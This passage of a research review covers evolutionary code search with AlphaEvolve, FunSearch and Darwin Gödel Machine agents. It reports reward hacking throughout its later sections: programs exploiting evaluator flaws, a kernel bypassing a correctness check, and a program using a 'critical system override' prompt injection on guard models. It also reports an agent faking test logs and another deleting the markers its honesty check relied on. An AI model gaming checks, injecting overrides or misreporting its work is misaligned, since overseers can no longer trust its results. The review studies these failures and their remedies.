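AlphaEvolve evolved the function in a simulation based on past workloads, and Google tested it on more recent ones before using it everywhere. Later measurements showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind published the announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it. The function influences how an enormous amount of computing is shared out, but it allocates none to itself. It only outputs a number for each machine, and it can't assign a job to a machine that lacks room for the job.

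A second project sped up a kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel performs matrix multiplications used to train Gemini. It divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shape and the chip's design. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the size, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of training time.

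AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel that language models use, by 32% in one configuration. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the design of a Google AI chip. Google's other design software independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the circuit result is weaker evidence of AlphaEvolve's value than the scheduling function or the kernels.

Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, so training Gemini faster also helps produce better versions of AlphaEvolve. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues described the gains from this loop as moderate and said each cycle took months. In every cycle, people chose what to optimise and decided whether to use the result.

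### Wider use and general release in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May 2026, reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It also lists results from other fields:

| Field | Reported result |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Electricity grids | A neural network finds workable solutions to a power-flow problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
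| Quantum computing | Circuits with one-tenth of the error of earlier designs |
| Databases | 20% less extra data written to storage by Google's Spanner database |
| Delivery routes | 10.4% more efficient routes for the company FM Logistic |
| AI training | Training speed doubled for a large model at the payments company Klarna |

The list includes only successes that the company chose to report. It is good evidence that AlphaEvolve is useful in many fields, but it does not show how often new projects succeed.

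Google first offered AlphaEvolve to selected business customers in December 2025. Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* on 9 July 2026 that all Google Cloud customers could use it. The release makes many more people responsible for the evaluator. InfoQ's *alphaevolve generally available* (2026) warns that building an evaluator takes substantial work, because it has to measure every property the user cares about. Customers may also be responsible for containing the evolved code. The introductory examples in Google Cloud's developer guide, *Use AlphaEvolve*, run evolved programs on the user's own computer with a standard Python command, which does not isolate them from the rest of the machine.

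### What people supply and what the system decides

Novikov and colleagues summarise the division of labour by saying that a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". In more detail, it looks like this:

| | People | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Choose the problem and write the evaluator | No part in this |
| Code | Write a working program and mark the blocks that may change | Edits the marked blocks |
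| Prompt | Supply background and advice | Chooses which past programs to include, and can write some of the instructions |
| Search | Set limits on time and computing | Chooses parents, and evolves the strategy that a search program follows |
| Result | Review the winning program and decide whether to use it | Ranks the candidates |

Gorantala and colleagues followed this pattern when they used AlphaEvolve to speed up a form of encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it. They supplied well-optimised code, a description of the chip and a list of possible improvements. Their evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran each program on them, decrypted the output and rejected any program that gave a wrong answer. It also checked that the encryption remained strong enough. Programs that passed scored higher the faster they ran on a real chip.

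Within 24 hours on 100 chips, AlphaEvolve reduced the time for the main operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. The largest gain came from removing a conversion between number formats, which was unnecessary because the original format could represent every value. Another gain came from rearranging a loop so that it reused shared data instead of loading it repeatedly. This worked because the data, about 3.5 megabytes, fitted into the chip's fast memory. The score measured only speed, so it did not penalize using that memory.

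A programmer reviewed the best program before adding it to the encryption library. Gorantala and colleagues want to automate this step, but proving that evolved code always behaves the same as the original is an unsolved research problem.

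## How much of the gain comes from selection

When AlphaEvolve finds a better program, the improvement may come from selection, but it may also come from the language model's existing programming ability, advice from people, or luck over thousands of attempts. If selection contributes little to evolved programs, it is unlikely to make them power-seeking.

Selection can happen in a single round, when a model writes many programs and someone keeps the best. It becomes cumulative when variants of the best programs are made and compete in turn, so small improvements add up over generations. Zador and LeCun's account of animal instincts depends on cumulative selection.

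### Ablations of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch without cumulative selection on the admissible set with 3,003 vectors. In this version, the language model always received the original prompt, and they kept the best program it wrote. They also removed other parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
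| One parent in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton, so the model's code has to list the vectors in order | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few for these counts to mean much. The average set size is more informative, and it fell most when the researchers removed evolution or the skeleton.

The researchers also ran the evolutionary loop with random mutations from a hand-written list of operations in place of the language model. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 vectors of the full set, so selection among random changes closed at most about four-fifths of the gap between the starting function's result and the full set. That was better than the researchers had expected, though they had tuned the mutations to make some of FunSearch's best programs reachable.

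Novikov and colleagues ran similar ablations of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Their "no evolution" version gave the model the same initial program every time. With the same computing budget, it did worse than the complete system on both problems, as did a version without background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, results were also worse when they used only a small model or let AlphaEvolve change only one part of the program.

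These ablations are good evidence that building on earlier programs helps. They are weaker evidence that selection helps, because a model that always starts from the same program is shown none of the earlier attempts, good or bad. A better test would show the model earlier programs without favouring the ones with high scores.

### Simple baselines and matched budgets

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran such a test in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, comparing evolutionary systems with two simple methods. Independent sampling uses a model to generate many separate programs and keeps the best. Sampling in rounds also adds randomly chosen programs from the previous round to the model's prompt. Any program that runs without errors is eligible, so a high score doesn't improve its chance of being chosen. The researchers still pick the program with the highest score at the end.

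The table shows how often each simple method matched or beat an evolutionary system under the same limit. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and AIDE is designed for machine learning competitions.

| Tasks | Limit per task | Compared with | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Programming contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
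| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the machine learning competitions, seeing earlier programs helped a lot even though the method did not favour the better ones. Similarly, choosing parents at random had barely lowered EvoPrompt's scores. One of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs, so careless use of the system is unlikely to explain the results. However, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so luck could have affected those results a lot.

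The budgets were also small. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve found 402 spheres and the two simple methods each found 438, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap could have several causes.

How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. On one problem in analysis, where lower is better, every method improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The gain from the new formulation was roughly 20 times the gain from search.

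They also found that selection can favour scaffolds that scored well by luck. When systems evolved scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower on a new set of questions than on those used for selection. The drop was only about 5 points for a simple scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The new questions were probably harder, which explains part of both drops. But repeated tests showed that the evolved scaffolds had never been as good as their original scores suggested.

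Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, reached a more favourable conclusion about elaborate systems. They compared their own system, CodeEvolve, with the open-source systems ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. All three used the same small open model and the same budget, with three runs per problem. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems, OpenEvolve on two and ShinkaEvolve on one. Since all three systems use selection, the comparison mainly measures the quality of their designs.

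The ablations by Assumpção and colleagues are more relevant. In one problem, a program must fit 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Only the complete CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's published result. A simpler form of evolution and repeated prompting with the initial program did not. With 26 circles, the simpler form needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the complete system. So the details of evolution can matter, but the researchers did not test a version that passed on earlier programs regardless of their scores.

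### Inside 121 runs

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded every step of 121 search runs because final scores cannot show how a search reached its result. Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers four systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX, which also changes its search strategy as it goes. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Five language models wrote the changes to the programs. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together the runs produced 10,672 programs.

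The researchers traced each winning program back through its parents to the starting program. The median lineage had six steps on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. A typical run produced about 100 programs, so roughly 95% of them were not ancestors of the winner. Some of these may still have contributed as extra examples in prompts.

A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. The most common type was tuning numbers such as a step size. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score, and edits that made the code more efficient had 1.61 times. Edits that added or removed an outside library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but this figure is the least reliable because the model's labels for that type agreed poorly with a researcher's.

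Tuning did contribute to the results. It was about 1.3 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general. But it often didn't require evolution. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned them with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for finding good settings in few trials. It adjusted about six numbers in each program, used 24 evaluations, and improved 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final winners of the same runs, and 13 did at least as well.

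The searches also kept undoing their own changes. About 30% of added lines had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. In one run, a setting changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back, and then the original value disappeared and returned again. The share of restored lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. According to an appendix, the measure also counts comments and lines that returned with different numbers, so the share of exact restorations may be below 30%. The repetitiveness that Gurkan and colleagues found in some models could explain the returning lines.

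In another experiment, the researchers took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best score in a run and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. This suggests that the gains did not depend on one exact mutation. However, the parent program may already have scored nearly as well, so the model may have reproduced less than 76% of each improvement.

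Higher scores did not always mean better programs. The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which decide the real ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 results on the private tests. Nine had also improved there, nine had got worse and twelve had not changed. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's program lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Selection worked in these cases, but it favoured programs that fitted the public tests.

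### Results from single prompts

A capable enough model may not need a search loop. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial results for 372 open mathematical problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

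Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Choosing the successes is a single round of selection, because a successful proof does not become the parent of further attempts. The model may have tried and dropped many ideas within an attempt, but this is one agent's reasoning and involves no population of competing programs.

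The release is not a controlled comparison with AlphaEvolve. Most of its results are proofs, whereas AlphaEvolve usually searches for objects that a program can score. OpenAI's model is also much more capable than the models AlphaEvolve used in 2025, and a search loop might improve its results. But hundreds of new results from single prompts are strong evidence that difficult discoveries do not require cumulative selection among programs.

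### What a short lineage can and cannot change

Earlier experiments in digital evolution had far longer lineages. Ray's run of fifteen billion instructions in Tierra probably lasted tens of thousands of generations. Its programs filled about 48,000 instructions of memory. If copying each of these took about ten executed instructions, replacing the whole population took about 480,000, so the run had time for about 31,000 generations.

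Small advantages need that kind of time. Suppose one program in 1,000 has a trait that gives it 5% more offspring than its rivals. Its share of the population, relative to theirs, grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. Ignoring luck and new mutations, the trait spreads as follows:

| Generations | Share of programs with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 95% |

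After six generations, a trait with a small advantage is still almost as rare as it was at the start. But selection in FunSearch is so strong that an edit with a large advantage can take over the population quickly. A short lineage therefore does not protect against a harmful trait that raises the score a lot in one step.

Short lineages make it hard for selection to build complex behaviour out of many small improvements. A lineage of four to six steps has little room for a sequence like the one in Tierra, where parasites evolved, then resistant hosts, then hyperparasites. Larger budgets allow somewhat longer lineages, and AlphaEvolve's search program for matrix multiplication took 15 mutations.

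A language model can still make a complex change in a single step. On three problems that Assumpção and colleagues examined closely, between 86% and 94% of CodeEvolve's edits covered at least 80% of the parent's code. Six edits of this size can change a program more than thousands of random mutations would. But any complex behaviour that appears in one edit comes mainly from what the base model learned in training, because selection has not yet acted on it.

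The base model's tendencies can also spread without selection. Suppose a model reserves more memory than it needs in one edit out of ten, and later edits leave that code in place. After six edits, the chance that a lineage contains such code is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, even if the extra memory never affects the score.

A short run also does little to remove a trait that slightly lowers the score. If half the programs have a trait that gives them 5% fewer offspring, about 42% still have it after six generations. Selection would eventually make the trait rare, but only long after the run has ended.

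EvoTrace includes a harmless example of how models' coding habits differ. On one contest problem, lines that returned with only their numbers changed made up 44% of the changed code with Gemini 3 Flash, 26% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20% with DeepSeek's reasoning model. The form of the request mattered even more, since DeepSeek's share fell to 2% when it had to rewrite whole programs instead of proposing edits. None of EvoTrace's nine edit types covers taking unnecessary resources, so the dataset does not show how often models write acquisitive code. In lineages this short, that rate could matter more than a small selection advantage.

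## Evolved programs that exploit their evaluators

An edit that multiplies a program's score can spread through the population even in a short run. Exploiting a flaw in the evaluator can produce such a jump, as when GenProg passed a sorting test by returning an empty list. Users of AlphaEvolve and similar systems still run into this reward hacking.

### A list with a false length

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward hacking was a frequent cause of failure in a study that gave 11 mathematicians from American and European universities access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks and analysed their messages and experiment records.

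One mathematician described a program that created its own type of list and redefined "length". In Python, a program can define a new type of object and choose what number is returned as its length. If an evaluator scores a list of points by its length, a program could return three points in a list whose stated length is 1,000.

This trick works even though AlphaEvolve can't change the evaluator's code, because the evaluator relies on an object that the program supplies. An evaluator could avoid the problem by accepting only plain numbers, for example written to a file, and counting them itself.

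Partial credit can also steer the search toward the wrong problem. AlphaEvolve works best when scores rise gradually, so users often reward programs for coming close. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. Rewarding programs for slicing most of the edges would guide the search, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that complete solutions would still score best.

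The study is good evidence that hacks occur in ordinary use, even when users are experts on their problems. Bäuerle and colleagues did not count the hacks, so the study does not show how common they are.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

A flawed evaluator can also mislead a system's developers. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels for Nvidia's chips. The company reported that many of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outside programmers soon tested the published code and found that a kernel listed as about 150 times faster was about three times slower.

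Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. A kernel that doesn't need to produce the right answer can skip most of the computation, so a search that rewards speed will strongly favour any way around that check. The company then tightened the evaluator.

### Loopholes in mathematical scores

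Georgiev and colleagues encountered reward hacking in the first of their 67 problems. They were looking for a curve that overlaps well with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap, over all shifts between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under the curve. Mathematicians had proved that this score cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any curve, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that scored above this limit.

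These curves exploited how the evaluator calculated areas. A computer often estimates the area under a curve from its height at a limited number of points. If a curve is low at those points and high between them, the estimate will be too small. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only curves made of flat steps of a fixed width, whose area is a sum of rectangles. They did not retry the problem, but this restriction worked well on several related ones.

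A second loophole came from a mathematical mistake in the score. A graph is a set of points, with some pairs connected. The problem is to find, for each possible share of connected pairs, the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted them by these two shares, joined neighbouring points on the plot with straight lines, and rewarded a small area under the lines.

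The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two of its points can pass below the curve. The table shows this for two graphs, one with half of all pairs connected and one with two-thirds.

| Share of pairs connected | Smallest possible share of triangles | Straight line | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7/12 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

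At 7/12, the line gives a value that no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its total area was smaller than the true minimum.

The corrected evaluator used only upper limits that follow from each graph. Removing connections never adds triangles, so a graph's value is also an upper limit for every smaller share of connections. For larger shares, the limit rises by at most three times the increase in the share. These limits are never below the true curve, so a program could lower its score only by finding better graphs. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct solution.

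Georgiev and colleagues closed some loopholes in advance. In a problem about distances between the corners of a polygon, they penalised polygons with two neighbouring corners very close together, because programs might otherwise have squeezed them together to make the distances look equal. In the problem about touching cylinders, programs might have exploited rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator checked that the cylinders touched inside a cube with sides of length 100.

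### Language models as part of the test

Evolved programs can exploit a language model that takes part in their evaluation. Georgiev and colleagues used such a model in a game where evolved programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct answer and lost 10 for each question it asked a cheap language model that had access to the function. The model was supposed to answer simple questions without revealing the function.

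Early programs sent the model sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs used wordings that made the model reveal the function in its answer, and the best ones did this as quickly as possible. The researchers closed this loophole by restricting the model's answers to "yes" or "no", but the answers were often wrong, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

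In a second experiment, three cheap language models played guards in a logic puzzle. One always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about a particular door. Three doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and a program could ask two questions before choosing a door. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its complicated questions.

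AlphaEvolve first made the questions clearer, which raised the average to $94. The language model that wrote the programs then proposed prompt injection (adding text that overrides another model's instructions), writing that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The winning program told the guards that a "critical system override" required them to answer truthfully, and earned $110 every time. Because the flawed guards had penalised a correct solution, a program that avoided the puzzle altogether had an advantage.

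Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way* that language models can also manipulate labelling systems to make their performance look as good as possible. Their collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour mostly excludes demonstrations that researchers staged to test for misbehaviour, so it is better evidence of what happens in ordinary research. Like the earlier collection on digital evolution, it can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

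### How a hack spreads through an archive

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) studied reward hacking in their system, Vesper. Vesper resembles AlphaEvolve, but a coding agent writes each new program and can test and correct it before submitting it. The archive has five islands with at most five programs each. Vesper selects a parent from the top fifth of an island's programs 70% of the time, which means a single program when the island is full, and otherwise selects from the rest.

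Suppose a hack appears on a full island and gets the highest score. Suppose also that its offspring keep the hack and replace honest programs. If *h* of the five programs contain the hack, the chance that the next parent contains it is

0.7 + 0.3 × (*h* − 1)/4.

This is 70% with one hacked program and 92.5% with four. On average, the hack fills the island after about five new programs. Every 50 programs, the islands copy their best programs to their neighbours in a ring. If the copies go both ways, the hack reaches all five islands in two rounds.

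Vesper selects by rank, so a hack with a score of 10 billion has no more offspring than one that barely beats the best legitimate program. The size of the score would matter much more in FunSearch, where a program's chance of becoming a parent rises exponentially with its score. PromptBreeder's tournament would slow the hack's spread, because a lineage can at most double in size each generation. AlphaEvolve's archive would also limit the spread, since a hack can replace legitimate programs only in the cells it falls into.

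Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one hack can make the rest of a search almost meaningless. They tested Vesper on the 26-circle problem that Assumpção and colleagues had used, where the score is the sum of the radii of circles packed into a square of side 1. Without protection against hacks, the highest scores were above 10 billion, but the best valid program scored 2.63599, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's published result. That program may have appeared before the hack, on another island, or in the other of the two runs. A coding agent can also replace a hack with valid code.

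### Remedies and their measured effects

A proven limit is a cheap way to catch the worst hacks. In the circle problem, the total area of the circles cannot exceed 1. If the radii are *r*₁ to *r*₂₆, then

(*r*₁ + … + *r*₂₆)² ≤ 26(*r*₁² + … + *r*₂₆²) ≤ 26/π,

so their sum is at most about 2.877. When reporting runs without hack detection, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3. Such a limit cannot catch a hack that raises the score from 2.63 to 2.65.

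Exact arithmetic can catch smaller hacks, but it is slow. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that could make rounding errors with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a problem about polynomials, they measured values at a limited number of points during the search and checked the final results at more points. Checking only at the end prevents false claims, but the search may already have used most of its compute on hacks.

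AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that looks for known weaknesses in an evaluator before the run begins. Users can also test their evaluator on their own computer. Bäuerle and colleagues found the critique agent effective against common hacks, but new ones still often emerged during runs. They acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools work, and they did not compare users with and without the critique agent. Many of the mathematicians ran a short experiment first, looked for suspicious results, then corrected the evaluator and restarted. Pictures of the results helped them spot problems without reading programs of more than 1,000 lines.

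After scoring each candidate, Vesper has a separate agent read the code and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper does not use rejected programs as parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this with two models, with and without access to a database of past attempts. Each combination had two runs with the same budget of 40 million tokens.

| Model that wrote the programs | Database | Programs rejected as hacks | Best valid score with detection | Best valid score without detection |
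|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

With detection, the stronger model's best valid score was the same in one case and lower in the other, so the table does not support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that detection improved that model's results. Part of the reason may be that the model produced about a quarter fewer programs when some of the budget went to detection. Two runs are too few to measure the effect reliably. Detection did keep the inflated scores out of the results.

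They also conclude that more capable models produce more hacks. The weaker model wrote only about 100 programs per run, but that probably does not explain why none were hacks. If each program had a 7.8% chance of being a hack, independently of the others, the chance of no hacks in 101 programs would be about 0.03%. The weaker model also had no impossible scores when detection was off, so the detector did not miss large hacks. The conclusion still rests on two models and one problem. The 0% also covers only hacks that the detector recognised, and it might have missed subtle ones.

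A language model that does the scoring can instead compare two candidates rather than give each a number. Fooling the judge once then earns a candidate one win rather than an enormous score. This slows the spread of a hack but does not eliminate it, because a candidate that reliably fools the judge will keep winning.

### Exploiting a score and acquiring resources

A program can exploit a scoring flaw without being disposed to seek power or resources, though people sometimes treat reward hacking as evidence that a system wants power. The list with a false length only raised the program's score. In the game with hidden functions, the hack even saved resources by reducing the number of questions the programs had to spend them on. The logic puzzle was scored in dollars, but the programs could not spend them.

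Such hacks can reasonably be seen as a warning. They show that selection favours whatever the evaluator rewards, including behaviour its designers did not foresee and would have forbidden. If taking extra memory or interfering with other programs raised the score, selection would favour that too. Dharna and colleagues argue similarly that, in AI in general, the same optimisation produces both valuable discoveries and harmful exploits. They add that developers cannot guarantee a system's safety if it can find creative ways around its restrictions.

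The logic puzzle comes closest to acquisition, because the winning program took control of the guards by overriding their instructions. The base model described the plan as an attack. This is good evidence that a search can move from solving a problem to controlling part of the test. It is weaker evidence of a general tendency to seek control, since AlphaEvolve tried honest questions first and controlling the guards raised the score directly.

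The opposing view is that a hack shows only that the test was badly written. The graph problem supports this view. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only to produce lists of numbers, without explaining the problem, so the model had no information about the intended rules it was breaking. When they corrected the score, the same system found the right answer. GenProg also produced hacks, through random mutations that involved no understanding of the tests.

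But correcting one test doesn't stop programs from exploiting the next. The mathematicians in the interview study had to keep closing loopholes, and most users of a search system can't foresee every way to score well. Reward hacking is therefore strong evidence that an evaluator may reward acquisition by mistake, but only weak evidence that an evolved program would acquire things when doing so brings no reward.

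An experiment could test the two claims separately. Researchers could take a program that had evolved to exploit an evaluator, correct the flaw, and run the program again with access to spare memory and other machines that could not improve its score. A program that had only learned to exploit the flaw would leave these resources alone, whereas one with an acquisitive disposition would still try to use them. For a short function that only does arithmetic, anyone who reads the code can predict the result, but the result is much harder to predict for an agent that chooses its actions as it runs.

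## Evolving agents instead of programs, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers have also applied evolutionary search to agents. These candidates open files, run commands, read the results and choose what to do next, so the phrase "programs, not agents" doesn't describe them well. In most of these systems, the search changes only the scaffold around a language model, not the model itself.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. The name refers to the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that changes its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks.

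### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The search begins with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. It then produces 80 new agents, each in the following way:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Show a second language model the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the hidden tests. Ask it for one general improvement.
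3. Give this proposal to the parent as a programming task. The parent edits its own code, which produces the child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The tasks come from two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains smaller exercises in six programming languages.

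An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has rarely used. The table applies the formula to an invented archive of three agents.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of becoming the next parent |
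|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |

C solves the most tasks, but B is the most likely to be chosen as a parent. Each working child an agent produces makes it less likely to be chosen again, although its children can become parents too.

A child inherits its parent's code, prompts and tools, but no memory of the tasks its parent worked on. An agent runs until it finishes a task or reaches a time limit, and afterwards only its code remains in the archive. Its conduct outside the benchmark matters only because it writes its child's code, so an agent that damages its own editing tools leaves no working child. In AlphaEvolve, by contrast, a candidate does nothing to produce its offspring.

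### Where the gains came from

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Evolved agents could replace part of a file instead of all of it, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best one.

Some of these improvements also helped other models. The scaffold evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19% to 59.5%. The Polyglot scaffold, which evolved with o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

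Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the complete system with three simpler versions. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each working child replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

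Three runs of the complete system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with little variation, so that result is repeatable. The SWE-bench comparison is weaker because a run of the complete system cost about $22,000, while a run without self-editing or without an archive cost about $10,000.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used the public logs to study how the agents improved. If an edit responds to the failure that prompted it, it should repair that failure more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. A typical edit on SWE-bench repaired about seven tasks and broke about six.

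Selection can raise scores even if edits have no effect on average, because some edits help and the agents that inherit them have more offspring. He simulated runs in which the average effect was zero, and the typical one reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Without an archive, the simulated figure was 24% and the real one 23%. This is good evidence that selection was enough to produce the gains, but it does not rule out other causes. He also took the size of the edits' effects from the same logs, so the simulation is not an independent test.

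Self-editing helped mainly because more of the edits produced working agents. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit. On Polyglot the figures were 75% and 23%. The original agent became worse at editing the agents' code as that code changed, while the evolved agents could still edit it. An agent's ability to produce other working agents therefore affects which lineages grow, although neither benchmark measures it directly.

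### A perfect score without a solution

The researchers ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted internet access, and monitored changes to the agents' code. They found no harmful behaviour. They also looked for agents that had copied answers from the hidden tests, which the second language model could see, and found none.

Some agents reported work they had not done. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a log of successful software tests without running any. The log became part of the language model's input, so the agent continued as if its code had passed. This behavior came from a weakness of the language model, not from selection. The model tended to invent tool use when its input was very long.

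Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tried to remove the problem with a separate search of 150 rounds. The scaffold put special markers in its record of every real tool call, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a call that had never happened. Agents scored up to 2 points for using tools without inventing any calls.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 with an honest partial solution. Agent 114 got the full 2 points after only two modifications in its lineage, because its code no longer wrote the markers, although the agents had instructions not to change them. The check found no imitations because the model had no markers to imitate, but the model could still invent tool calls.

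AlphaEvolve's programs had also exploited their evaluators, but here the agent could edit part of the evaluation system itself. The edit is weak evidence of intent to deceive, since it replaced the markers with a more structured log format and may have been ordinary tidying. However, such hacks were more common when agents could see the checking code, which suggests that some edits did respond to the check. The researchers found the hack by reading the archive's record of changes.

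### Successors and the choice of parents

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the combined results of its clade, meaning all the agents descended from it. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can therefore be chosen as a parent again if its offspring do well. This rewards skill at self-modification more directly than the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but the descendants' success is still measured by benchmark results, and agents cannot change the selection rule.

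*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that gives the editor more information. The editor may see several attempts by one agent, or attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages. A child can therefore benefit from attempts by agents that are not its ancestors. The rule for choosing agents remains in the outer loop, where the agents cannot edit it.

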